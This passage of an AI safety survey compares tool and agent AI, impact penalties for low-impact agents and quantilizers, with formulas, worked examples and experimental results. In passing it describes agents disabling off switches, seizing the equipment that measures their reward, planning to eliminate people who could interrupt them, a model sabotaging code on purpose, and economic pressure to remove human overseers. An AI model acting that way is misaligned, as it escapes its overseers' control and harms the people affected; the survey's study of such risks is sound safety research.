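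One commenter objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and then stop would not create an agent that goes on for ever. The reply was that even if a tool is told to suggest a plan and stop, the plan can still include an agent. According to another comment in the thread, it is easy to construct a toy case in which the tool's top plan is to become an agent, and the question is how far such cases generalise.

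### Humans as a bottleneck

People may replace tools with agents even if no tool recommends it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern gives an economic reason: a human who must approve every action slows the system down.

The size of the loss follows from Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up one part of a process. Suppose the human accounts for a fraction *h* of the time each decision takes, and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

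1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*),

which can never exceed 1/*h*. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within tiny fractions of a second. If a human overseer causes half the delay, *h* is 0.5, and the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, however good its software becomes.

| Speed-up of the machine's part | Overall speed with the human | Overall speed without the human | Gain from removing the human |
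|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 2 | 2 times |
| 2 | 1.33 | 4 | 3 times |
| 10 | 1.82 | 20 | 11 times |
| 100 | 1.98 | 200 | 101 times |

At first the firm could double its speed by removing the overseer. Once the software is a hundred times faster, keeping the overseer makes the firm about a hundred times slower than a rival without one. The pressure to remove people therefore grows as the AI improves.

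The example is extreme, because traders compete on speed and the human causes half the delay. If a committee takes a day to approve a medical trial that lasts two years, removing the committee saves almost no time. The delay from human approval matters most where decisions are quick and numerous.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to the program and picked among its suggestions. Gwern writes that from around 2007, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

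The safety case for tools is weakened as well as the economic one, because people who rely on a tool lose the skill they need to check it, and a tool whose users approve everything it suggests is in practice an agent. The US Air Force has struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Gwern sees signs that work pressure is leading those pilots to approve decisions without checking them.

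Gwern adds that customers want results more than advice. Someone who asks for directions wants to get there, preferably without driving. Even Google Maps is a doubtful example of a tool. Gwern calls it a "secret agent" because its advice changes the traffic it reports on, and Google is presumably always testing changes that would make people use it more.

YouTube is a clearer case. Its recommender used to predict the next video a user would watch. YouTube then moved to a reinforcement-learning system, which learns from rewards and accounts for the later effects of its recommendations. The work's lead author called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said it could "lead the users toward a different state". The system still only displays suggestions, so it passes Karnofsky's test for a tool. But it optimises those suggestions for their effect on the user, which is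 the kind of advice Drexler wanted to avoid. A system can therefore leave the final click to a human and still not be a tool in the sense Karnofsky cared about.

### Whether agents are also more intelligent

Gwern also argues that agents learn and reason better than tools, which would matter even to a user with no rivals. A system that can choose which data to ask for and how long to think about a problem should outperform one that can only use the data it is given.

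A system that chooses its own examples can learn from far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find a point on a line from 0 to 1, and each example tells it whether the point lies to the left or the right. With examples at random positions, it needs roughly 1,000 to locate the point to within a thousandth. If it chooses the positions, it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs only about 10. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, reached professional level by learning to predict human moves. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that the human games did not contain.

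However, most of the choices on Gwern's list happen inside the computer, such as which parts of an input to process, which examples to train on and how to design a network. A tool in Karnofsky's sense can make all these choices and still only display its answer. AlphaGo's practice games affected only simulated boards. The evidence shows that a good tool needs a lot of freedom over its own computation, but not that it needs freedom to act in the world. A tool can't run a chemistry experiment to improve its knowledge, but it can recommend that humans run one.

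Giving software freedom over its computation may also be dangerous in itself. Gwern quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines software clever enough to plan its own search for a solution. It might find a plan that starts with acquiring more computing power and eliminating anything that could interrupt the search, including people. Bostrom thinks such plans "come into view" only when the software is clever enough. Gwern argues the converse, that nobody can build a tool that clever without bringing such plans into view. Unlike the bottleneck, this is the full safety-capability dilemma, because the same ability makes the tool both useful and dangerous. But the plan can lead to catastrophe only if the software carries out part of it while still searching, which its builders could try to prevent by restricting what the search can reach.

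Gwern supports the claim about intelligence with a short proof. Let *T* be the set of all policies available to a tool, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and let *G* be the set available to an agent. An agent can decide to do nothing except communicate, so every policy in *T* is also in *G*. For any measure of performance *V*, it follows that

best *V* in *G* ≥ best *V* in *T*.

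The inequality is correct, but it allows the two sides to be equal, so Gwern notes that a reader could accept the proof and still believe that tools and agents are equally intelligent. It also compares the best possible policies, while a developer gets only the policy that training finds. Gwern therefore assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it should stop acting, and a horizon long enough to benefit from exploring. Agents are also harder to train and can take much more computing power.

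A more serious gap in the proof concerns *V*. Suppose the builders want a good outcome, *U*, but can only train the system on an imperfect measure of it, *V*. The best tool policy might score 5 on both, while an agent policy that seizes control of the measuring equipment might score 9 on *V* and −100 on *U*. Training that maximises *V* would choose the tool policy from *T* but the disastrous one from *G*. Bounded designs are meant for this situation, where the extra options raise the score and ruin the outcome. The proof shows that the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool by the measure used in training, but not that its builders would be better off with it.

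By 2016 Karnofsky had moved some way towards Gwern's view. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy, the foundation he helped to lead, he wrote that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. His original proposal had relied on people being able to see how a system reaches its conclusions, and deep learning, which trains large neural networks, seemed to make that extremely hard. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but saw a greater risk than before that it would be infeasible.

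### An estimate of what tools would cost

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the policy research organisation RAND, puts a number on the economic argument. Sytsma compares an economy in which AI only assists people with one in which agents can replace them. Output *Y* in the agent economy is

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × (*H* + *wN*))^0.65,

where *K* is physical capital, *A* the level of technology, *H* the number of human workers, *N* the number of AI agents and *w* the number of humans whose work one agent can do. In the tool economy *N* is zero. Technology improves through research. Tools make each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, while agents join the research workforce in their own right. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy buys.

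Nobody knows the right values for many of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times from 2025 to 2045 with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The share of output spent on new computing hardware, for example, varied from 0.3% to 10%. The tool economy grew by 2.0% a year on average, barely more than the 1.8% of an economy without further AI. The agent economy grew by 5.8%, so the average gap was 3.8 percentage points, and the median gap was 2.6. By 2045 the agent economy's output was on average about 3.6 times as large.

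A few runs with explosive growth pull that last figure up. At the agent economy's median growth rate of 4.6% a year, output after twenty years is only about 1.65 times what it would be at 2.0%. That would still be a very large gap between two countries or two companies, but it is less than half the headline ratio.

The model's definitions also determine much of the result. Sytsma defines the tool economy as one limited by the size of the human population, and calls the agents' faster growth "unsurprising" for that reason. In the model, tools raise output only by speeding up research, so it leaves out the direct gains from software that lets an accountant or a nurse do twice as much work. Each agent, by contrast, does the work of at least one average human and perhaps ten.

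The tool economy grew faster in about 2% of the runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points. In those runs the agents were inefficient and had little computing power. The agent economy can grow more slowly partly because its formula for research leaves out the help that tools give to human researchers. By Gwern's proof, a real economy with agents could also use tools, so these runs are weak evidence that a tool economy might grow faster.

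Sytsma also assumes that the agents are safe and do what people want. The model therefore estimates how much people would give up by choosing tools if agents carried no risk, which is not an argument against caution. To match the agents' advantage up to 2045, tools would need to bring other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's output, depending on how strongly people dislike risk. If the growth gap continued after 2045, those benefits would need to be worth 2.4 to 7.7 times a year's output.

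Those sums are small compared with the cost of a catastrophe. If people would pay, say, a hundred years' output to prevent one, tools would justify their cost up to 2045 if they lowered the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points. But everyone benefits from safety, while much of the profit from an agent goes to whoever deploys it. Sytsma estimates that getting self-replicating agents one year sooner would be worth about 60% of a year's output, which suggests how tempting it would be to hurry. The model has only one economy, so it leaves out the further pressure a country would feel if a rival adopted agents first.

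### Bounded services and rules against agents

Drexler disputes the claim that competition favours general agents. He proposes that developers meet the demand for AI with many separate services, each for a bounded task, which he collectively calls comprehensive AI services. Translation is one of his examples of a service that could become superhuman and remain safe. The collection would be as general as any single agent because it would include services that develop new ones.

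This loosens Karnofsky's limit. A service may act, and may even contain a trained agent, as long as its task is bounded. So Drexler can accept that a trading program must run without a human in the loop and still deny that the firm needs an AI to decide its strategy. He argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, which are few and slow enough for humans to make. In AI research, people could guide and monitor the work from outside the fast inner loop without slowing it down.

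This is a good answer to the Amdahl example, where the problem is having a human involved in every decision. It is less convincing if companies want one system that can take on any job, and AI companies have moved from chatbots to agents. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that companies do this because it makes business sense and users want it. Drexler concedes that his services could help people build dangerous agents, and that the services reduce the problem of controlling such agents but don't solve it.

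Other supporters of tool AI would use the law to change the incentives. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in 2024 that developers pursue tools under safety standards. According to Sytsma's summary of his position, controllable tools could transform health care, climate policy and economic development without the existential risks of unbounded AGI. Such rules act directly on competitive insufficiency, because tools don't have to compete with agents if the law keeps agents off the market.

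One compromise is to admit agents gradually. Sytsma cites Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), who find that adopting a risky technology slowly can be the best policy because people learn about the risks as they go. But in Sytsma's own model, economies in which agents make up less than a quarter of researchers grow only slightly faster, and the large gains come when agents do nearly all the research. If that is right, a country that admitted a few agents would gain little and still be under pressure to admit more.

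*LLMs as a planning overhang* suggests that society might do better to speed up research on agents and slow down work on tools that plan than to restrict agents and promote language models as tools. It expects people to build agents anyway, and the better the planning tools are by then, the more capable the first agents will be. The argument depends on the restriction failing. If a ban on agents held, better tools would simply be a benefit, but if it collapsed after ten years, the first agents could use planning software that had improved for all of that time.

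In 2012, Karnofsky responded to people who had told him that developers would race to build agents to gain power before anyone else did. He argued that developers that reckless would not wait for a theory of how to make agents friendly either, because applying it would slow them down as much as ordinary caution would. He therefore thought the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. A commenter doubted that any law or "gentleman's agreement" could last, and suggested that by 2080 a student with $200 might be able to buy enough computing power to build an agent in a week.

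Byrnes's defense of oracles also applies to tools, since the student could just as easily ignore the design for a carefully aligned agent. The comment *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* similarly argues that anyone who can build an aligned AGI can probably use the same methods to build a misaligned one, so the risk that somebody will turn a tool into an agent is "hardly an argument" against research on tools.

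The bottleneck and the RAND estimate thus support the prediction that, without rules, people will abandon tools for agents wherever agents are more profitable. Neither identifies a task that people using a tool could not do given enough time. To show that tools cannot work, a critic would have to argue either that people cannot safely judge the plans a tool displays or that a search powerful enough to find those plans is already dangerous. A law against agents would not answer either objection, because both apply even when tools face no competition from agents.

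## Low-impact agents penalised for changing the world

A low-impact agent may act on the world, unlike an oracle or a tool, but it loses reward for changing anything beyond its task. The proposal is meant for goals that are harmless in a weak system but dangerous in a strong one. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI told to filter the spam from one email account. A weak AI would sort messages, but a very powerful one could shut down the internet. Its builders could never list and forbid every such disaster, so Armstrong and Levinstein want the agent to avoid large changes of every kind.

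Most versions of the proposal have the same form. For each thing the agent might do, let *r* be its reward for the task and *d* its impact, a measure of how far the result departs from a baseline. The baseline is usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The agent maximises

*r* − λ × *d*,

where λ (lambda) is a number that the builders choose. At λ = 0 the agent ignores its impact, and if λ is large enough it does nothing at all. Armstrong and Levinstein saw the problem at both ends. Their first challenge was to define low impact, and their second was to keep the impact from being too low for the agent to be useful.

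The penalty restrains the agent only if the agent maximises the penalised reward. Training could instead leave it with some other aim, as it could with the counterfactual oracle.

### When a good value of λ exists

Suppose an agent has three options. A useful act has reward 10 and impact 4, a harmful act has reward 12 and impact 5, and doing nothing scores zero. The harmful act earns more because the reward is an imperfect measure of what the builders want.

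| λ | Useful act | Harmful act | Doing nothing | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 0 | Harmful act |
| 2.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 | Useful act |
| 3 | −2 | −3 | 0 | Nothing |

The agent chooses the useful act when λ is between 2 and 2.5. If the useful act also had an impact of 5, the harmful act would score two points more at every λ. The agent would do harm below 2.4 and nothing above it, so no value of λ would make it choose the useful act.

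Nor is it enough for the harmful act to have the larger impact. If the useful act's impact is 4.2, it beats the harmful act only when λ is above 2.5, but by then it scores less than doing nothing. In general, let the useful act have reward *r*₁ and impact *d*₁, and let the harmful act have a higher reward *r*₂ and impact *d*₂. A suitable λ exists only if

*d*₂ / *d*₁ > *r*₂ / *r*₁.

A setting that is both safe and useful exists only if the ratio of the harmful act's measured impact to the useful act's is greater than the ratio of their rewards. In the original example, these ratios are 1.25 and 1.2, so the condition only just holds.

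Armstrong and Levinstein reduce this difficulty by capping the task reward. With a cap of 10, the harmful act would earn no more than the useful one, and any λ above 0 and below 2.5 would select the useful act. Without a cap, a harmful plan that earned a thousand times the reward would need more than a thousand times the impact for any λ to select the useful act. But a cap cannot help if the measure gives both acts the same impact.

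*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) suggests that builders look for a good λ by starting high and lowering it until the agent does something effective. The agent's first act will be the one with the most reward per unit of impact. In the original example, this is the useful act, which the agent takes once λ falls just below 2.5. If both acts have impact 5, the agent takes the harmful act first, once λ falls just below 2.4. The search therefore works when a good setting exists, but when none does, the builders find this out when the agent does harm.

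### Two measures of impact

Armstrong and Levinstein's first idea for measuring impact was to describe the world by billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The agent would estimate how much switching it on changed the probabilities of these variables' values. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that no AI could take over the world without disturbing many of them. Later researchers looked for measures they could compute, at least in small simulated worlds.

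Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, count the options that an agent destroys. Let *s* be the state of the world after the agent acts and *b* the baseline state. Let *R*(*s*, *x*) measure how easily the agent can get from *s* to another state *x*, from 0 if it can't get there to 1 if it is already there. Relative reachability is

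*d* = the average over all states *x* of max(*R*(*b*, *x*) − *R*(*s*, *x*), 0).

A room with one vase and two places where the agent can stand has four possible states, since the vase may be whole or broken with the agent in either place. If we ignore how many steps it takes to reach a state, *R* is 1 for any state the agent can reach. The agent can reach all four states while the vase is whole but only two once it is broken, so breaking it has an impact of 2/4, or 0.5. Walking around the vase has an impact of zero.

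Simpler measures depend only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, so they give the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking a hundred, but less than twice as large. In a room with many vases, breaking one puts half of all states out of reach, breaking two puts three quarters out of reach, and breaking ten puts 99.9% out of reach. The impact can never exceed 1. Suppose a useful task requires one irreversible step with an impact of 0.5, such as breaking an egg for an omelette. No harmful act can have more than twice that impact, so if one earns at least twice the reward, no λ will make the agent choose the useful task. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. That would help, but it would also build human values into the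 measure.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues propose, measures changes in what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. The builders supply a set of extra goals, which may be random. For each goal *i*, let *Q*ᵢ(*a*) be the total reward the agent could collect if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The impact of *a* is

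*d* = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(∅)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(∅).

For example, suppose two extra goals have values of 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing, and 8 and 7 if it takes some action. The action's impact is (2 + 1)/16, or about 0.19. The extra goals need not include the one the builders care about, because an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. A robot that breaks factory equipment becomes worse at many tasks, probably including the one its builders should have specified.

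The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses so that it covers an agent disabling its off switch. An agent about to be shut down will lose the ability to achieve anything if it does nothing. If it disables the switch, it keeps that ability, which is a gain relative to doing nothing, and a measure that counted only losses would ignore it.

Both measures depend on the baseline, the state with which the agent compares the world. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. In one of Krakovna's simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent takes the dish away because eating it is irreversible. Comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted removes that reason, but an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt then collects its reward and puts the vase back to be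 smashed, because it would have been smashed without the agent. Turner and colleagues avoid both results by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

Doing nothing is not always safe, however. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that an AI driving on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. The paper also describes environments where any action can have large and unpredictable effects, as a small movement can eventually change the weather. Nearly every action there leads to a different world from doing nothing, so the agent never acts unless the penalty's weight, λ, is small enough that it may do real damage. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting the detailed consequences of its actions, so a penalty that lets a weak agent work could stop a stronger one from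 acting.

### Gridworlds and SafeLife

Researchers first tested these measures in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes in each world and averaged the results over 20 runs. With the moment-by-moment baseline, both measures gave nearly ideal behaviour in the sushi and vase worlds and in a third where the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner. But for each test they tried eight values of λ, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that did best on a score reflecting what the designers really wanted. The results therefore show that a good setting existed in these worlds, but not that builders who couldn't measure the harm would have found it.

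The 2019 study by Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, each with a task and a possible side effect, such as bumping into a person or disabling the off switch. Agents that planned with the full measure did the task without the side effect wherever that was possible, and left the off switch alone. An agent without a penalty caused the side effect in three worlds. Relative reachability with the never-acted baseline failed in two, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses.

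In these worlds, the agent also became too cautious to be useful when λ exceeded 1. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, so the agent lost all ability to pursue its extra goals. The impact was therefore 1 and the score 1 − λ, which was negative, so the agent never went to the goal.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) provided a harder test. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. A small disturbance can spread across the grid, and the game has billions of states. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) rewarded SafeLife agents for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. They measured side effects by the damage to green patterns, which the reward ignored.

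The measure used only one extra goal. An agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number. They used that number as the reward for the extra goal. Training took five million steps on most tasks, with λ rising gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares the results with those of the same learning method without a penalty.

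| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | Somewhat higher | 28% as large |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | Lower | 63% as large |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% as large |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% as large |

Wainwright and Eckersley had suggested that avoiding side effects must reduce performance on the main task, an alignment tax. That may hold for an ideal agent, which already earns the highest possible reward. Trained agents earn less than that, and Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty had incidentally guided their agent's learning. A cruder penalty on any change from the starting state usually left the agent with no reward in the task with random yellow cells.

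The good results were still limited. When the researchers raised the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. In the main comparison, they tested the agents on the same levels used in training. They were also surprised that four or eight extra goals worked worse than one, so they did not fully understand why the measure worked. A penalty that leaves more than a quarter of the damage would be a poor defence against an agent capable of catastrophe.

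### Shah's three-way conflict

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a better measure would solve the problem. In discussions with Alexander Turner, the lead author of both studies, he argued that no impact measure can meet three requirements together:

- It does not depend on human values.
- It prevents every catastrophic plan.
- It leaves the agent able to do useful things.

It is easier to design an impact measure that meets any two of the three goals of safety, usefulness and independence from human values than one that meets all three. A measure that heavily penalises every action except doing nothing is safe and independent of human values, but the agent never acts. A measure based on human values could distinguish curing a disease from spreading one, but its designers would already have solved much of the problem of specifying those values, which the penalty was meant to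 let them avoid.

The λ example shows why the conflict is plausible. A cure and a plague might change equally many lives, and a measure that ignores whether people welcome the change may give both an impact of 5. Lindner and colleagues make a similar point about the weather. If an agent's movements affect the weather, the measure has to distinguish a slight change in next month's rain, which nobody minds, from a hurricane, which people mind a great deal.

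Turner wanted an impact measure that didn't depend on human values because a penalty that relies on teaching an AI those values may fail if the teaching fails, which is when people need the penalty most. He later withdrew his endorsement of the list of criteria in which he made this argument.

His main reply to Shah was that the failure of the measures invented so far was not enough to support a claim about every possible measure. Researchers had wrongly thought earlier problems were insoluble, and he had worked on his own measure for only two months. He added that critics had shown only that his agent could not use certain methods, and that nobody had named a goal it could not pursue in some low-impact way. Shah tentatively offered the example of designing a robot to care for elderly people. He suggested that either the agent could not produce the design, or some version of the measure would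 also allow a plan that led to catastrophe, for instance because people learned from the design how to build an unaligned AGI.

Turner also argued that the measure could reflect human values indirectly. If people are likely to switch off an agent for doing something they dislike, doing it changes what the agent can achieve, so the measure penalises the action without anyone having to define what people like. Shah thought this might help but would depend heavily on the situation. An agent might know that people want it to stop an asteroid and still be unable to do so within its limit. He added that if the measure relied mainly on human approval, it would no longer be independent of human values.

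Shah conceded that he had not proved his claim or given an argument strong enough that everyone should believe it. He came to treat it as a challenge that the inventor of any new measure should answer, which seems right. Attainable utility preservation offers some hope of preventing one kind of catastrophe, because an agent that seized control of the world would become far more able to achieve almost any goal, while one that assembled a chair would not. The measure could therefore assign a much higher impact to the first act without knowing what people value. It offers less protection against a harmless-looking design that people later misuse.

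The conflict is hardest to escape if the useful job is a pivotal act, because stopping everyone else from causing an AI catastrophe would change the world enormously. Armstrong and Levinstein propose loopholes that allow the agent one specific large effect, arguing that people can often describe the change they want more clearly than all the changes they fear. This may be true of deflecting an asteroid, but it is less clearly true of stopping every dangerous AI project, where the means matter as much as the result.

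### Penalties for language-model agents

*Low impact agency*, a 2023 review, still found many theoretical and practical problems in defining low impact, let alone building a low-impact agent. Researchers have since tried related methods on agents built from language models, mostly using other models to judge what counts as harm.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts Turner's penalty for this purpose. A strong model scores how useful each possible action would be, and several weaker models, the overseers, score the same actions for safety. An action's impact is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for a cautious default, so the method doesn't require calculating what the agent could achieve in the future.

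The method also changes λ as the agent works. After each step,

new λ = λ + η × (*l* − α),

where *l* is the harm observed, α is the average rate of harm that the users will tolerate, and η sets how fast λ changes. If η and α are both 0.1, a step with one unit of harm raises λ by 0.09, and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. The value of λ then holds steady when one step in ten does harm.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two text adventures, *Hero of Kendrickstone* and *Pendragon Rising*, from a collection that labels unethical choices such as theft and betrayal. They ran each game ten times for 100 steps.

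| Setting | *Hero*: violations | *Hero*: reward | *Pendragon*: violations | *Pendragon*: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Always the cautious default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |

In *Hero*, the loosest target cut violations by about 40% without reducing the reward. In *Pendragon*, the same target reduced the reward by about a fifth. In a separate coding test, the method kept deliberate sabotage by a stronger model close to the chosen rate, but the model solved fewer problems.

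Overman and Bayati also show why a fixed λ can fail. In their gridworld, an agent crosses land that fills with animals in summer and empties in winter, so the best λ changes with the season. With λ fixed at 0.2, the agent waited for up to 33 steps in a row in winter and visited only 19 squares, while an agent with an adjustable λ visited 36. The adjustable agent earned a reward of 70, against 62 for the fixed one, at almost the same overall rate of harm.

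The method provably keeps long-run average harm from exceeding the target, whatever situations the agent meets, provided that the default is harmless and a large enough λ makes the agent always choose it. In the three-act example, a λ of 2.5 is large enough, and the agent then does nothing. The guarantee therefore covers safety but not usefulness. Because it also concerns averages, and λ rises only after some harm has occurred, Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, the harms that the safety-capability dilemma is about.

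In Shah's terms, the method gives up independence from human values. In the text adventures, separate overseers check for harm, dishonesty, unfairness and similar faults. Language models can make such judgements well enough to improve an agent's behaviour, so this approach is more practical than it was in 2018. But it brings back Turner's worry, because the overseers may share the blind spots of the agent they judge.

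Other recent work is less closely related to the original formula. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, studied language-model agents that did favours for each other without the required review. On tasks designed as traps, 43.7% of these favours harmed a team outside the exchange, although a safe alternative always existed. Confining each agent to its own task would rule out both these favours and harmless ones. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, use constraints instead of a penalty. Their method prompts a model to consider which safety limits apply to its task, then searches for actions within them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a guard called POLAR that blocks tool use when the action would be hard to reverse. Krakovna and colleagues had preferred a penalty to such rules because a strict ban on irreversible actions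 would forbid making an omelette, however much somebody wanted one.

### Someone else's λ

Turner himself spent five minutes listing reasons to doubt that impact measures would help, because he wanted to understand why other researchers were pessimistic. Oliver Habryka, for example, had recommended a grant for him but wrote that work on impact measures was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of alignment. Turner included only reasons that he agreed with or thought a sensible critic might raise.

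Some of the problems concern what low-impact agents could do. A good measure of impact might work only for powerful agents, or might miss effects that an agent cannot predict. An AI would not learn what people value even from a perfect measure. Nobody had explained how low-impact agents would bring about a stable and good future.

Other reasons are competitive. A penalty takes time to implement and uses extra computing power, and training takes longer if the builders start with a cautious agent and relax it slowly. Turner worried most about a world where people know how to build powerful AI but not how to align it, which is where a penalty would matter most. Everyone would have to keep their agents cautious until somebody found a way to make the world safe, and a single person who set λ too low or dropped the penalty could cause a catastrophe.

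In the three-act example, a company that sets λ at 2.2 earns a reward of 10. A rival that sets it at 1.9 earns 12, at least until someone notices the harm. The rival only has to change one number, whereas turning an oracle into an agent takes some extra software. Turner and colleagues warned in 2020 that developers might "cut corners" on safety if the penalty reduced performance. Byrnes's reply about oracles applies here too, but the law he had in mind would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would need to agree on both the measure and the lowest acceptable λ.

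Christiano questioned whether low impact is the right aim in such a race. He expected people to need AI for large tasks, such as negotiating agreements and improving institutions, while the world changed faster and faster. He thought they were more likely to lose control gradually, over months or years, than because an AI meant to have a small effect suddenly had a large one. He thought low-impact agents would suit people who had already agreed not to transform the world with AI and wanted to avoid doing so by accident, but he considered such an agreement unlikely.

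Another commenter disliked giving people a slider from safety to capability and hoping they would leave it near the safe end. The commenter also objected that a penalised agent still searches as hard as it can for the highest score, so it will tend to find any flaw in the measure of impact. The commenter preferred to make the agent search less hard, as a quantilizer does, but accepted that such an agent might carelessly cause a disaster that a low-impact agent would try to avoid.

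## Quantilizers that optimise only up to a limit

A quantilizer limits how hard a system searches for a high score. This is meant to prevent over-optimisation, where a system pushes an imperfect score so high that the score no longer tracks what its builders want.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Two trains approach a junction with two switches, so the switches have four possible settings. People assign a value of 0.9 to the setting that sends both trains straight on, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two that make one train turn needlessly, and 0 to the one that makes both trains turn and crash. An AI has learned the first three values correctly but gives the crash a value of 1. If it optimises fully, it will crash the trains every time.

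The same thing can happen in any finite world. Suppose builders accept an AI if it disagrees with people about at most a fraction β of all possible states. Cross and colleagues prove that if β allows even one mistake, an AI that would bring about the worst state can pass this test, unless people regard some state as perfect. A junction with 30 switches has about a billion settings, and an AI that is wrong about only one of them can still choose the worst. The theorem does not show that such an AI is likely, and it assumes unlimited optimisation. Cross and colleagues see it as a reason to build systems that optimise less, such as quantilizers.

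A quantilizer picks an action at random from the top-scoring fraction *q* of a trusted base distribution, keeping the actions' relative frequencies. At *q* = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

Suppose that human signallers send both trains straight on 60% of the time, make one train turn needlessly nearly 40% of the time, and cause a crash once in a million times. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that uses the AI's faulty values ranks the crash first and sending both trains straight on second. The crash makes up one part in 100,000 of the top tenth, so the quantilizer crashes the trains once in 100,000 times and otherwise sends them straight on. It crashes them ten times as often as the signallers do, but it avoids their needless turns.

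### The bound on harm

Let *B*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the base distribution, and let *Q*(*a*) be its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction *q* and scales up the rest by 1/*q*, so that the probabilities again add up to 1. Every action therefore satisfies

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *B*(*a*) / *q*.

Let *c*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

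expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of the base) / *q*.

The proof does not use the scores, so the bound holds even if the system ranks the most harmful actions first. In this respect a quantilizer fits the definition of a bounded design better than the counterfactual oracle, whose safety depends on its motive. The quantilizer still has to draw its actions from the base and choose among them at random.

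The bound also covers delegation. An agent that accepts any good enough result might build a maximiser, since a maximiser would probably deliver one. As MIRI points out, a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the base rarely does. If people in the base build a maximiser once in a million times, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000. However, *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. A base drawn from the work of AI developers might also include a lot of agent-building.

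Taylor's 2016 paper proves that a quantilizer gets the highest expected score of any strategy whose expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the base's for every possible harm function. For any action *a*, one possible harm function puts all the harm on *a*, so the strategy can't give *a* a probability above *B*(*a*)/*q*. To get the highest expected score under that cap, a strategy should give the top-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next action, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

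The theorem assumes that the builders know nothing about which actions are harmful, and that whatever the score leaves out can only make an action worse. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens without the second assumption.

Let *k* be the expected harm from the base's hidden effects. If hidden effects are never good, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected score minus *k*/*q*. Suppose *k* is 0.1 and the average score is 10 for the whole base, 15 for its top tenth and 17 for its top hundredth. Imitation (*q* = 1) then guarantees 9.9, *q* = 0.1 guarantees 14, and *q* = 0.01 guarantees only 7.

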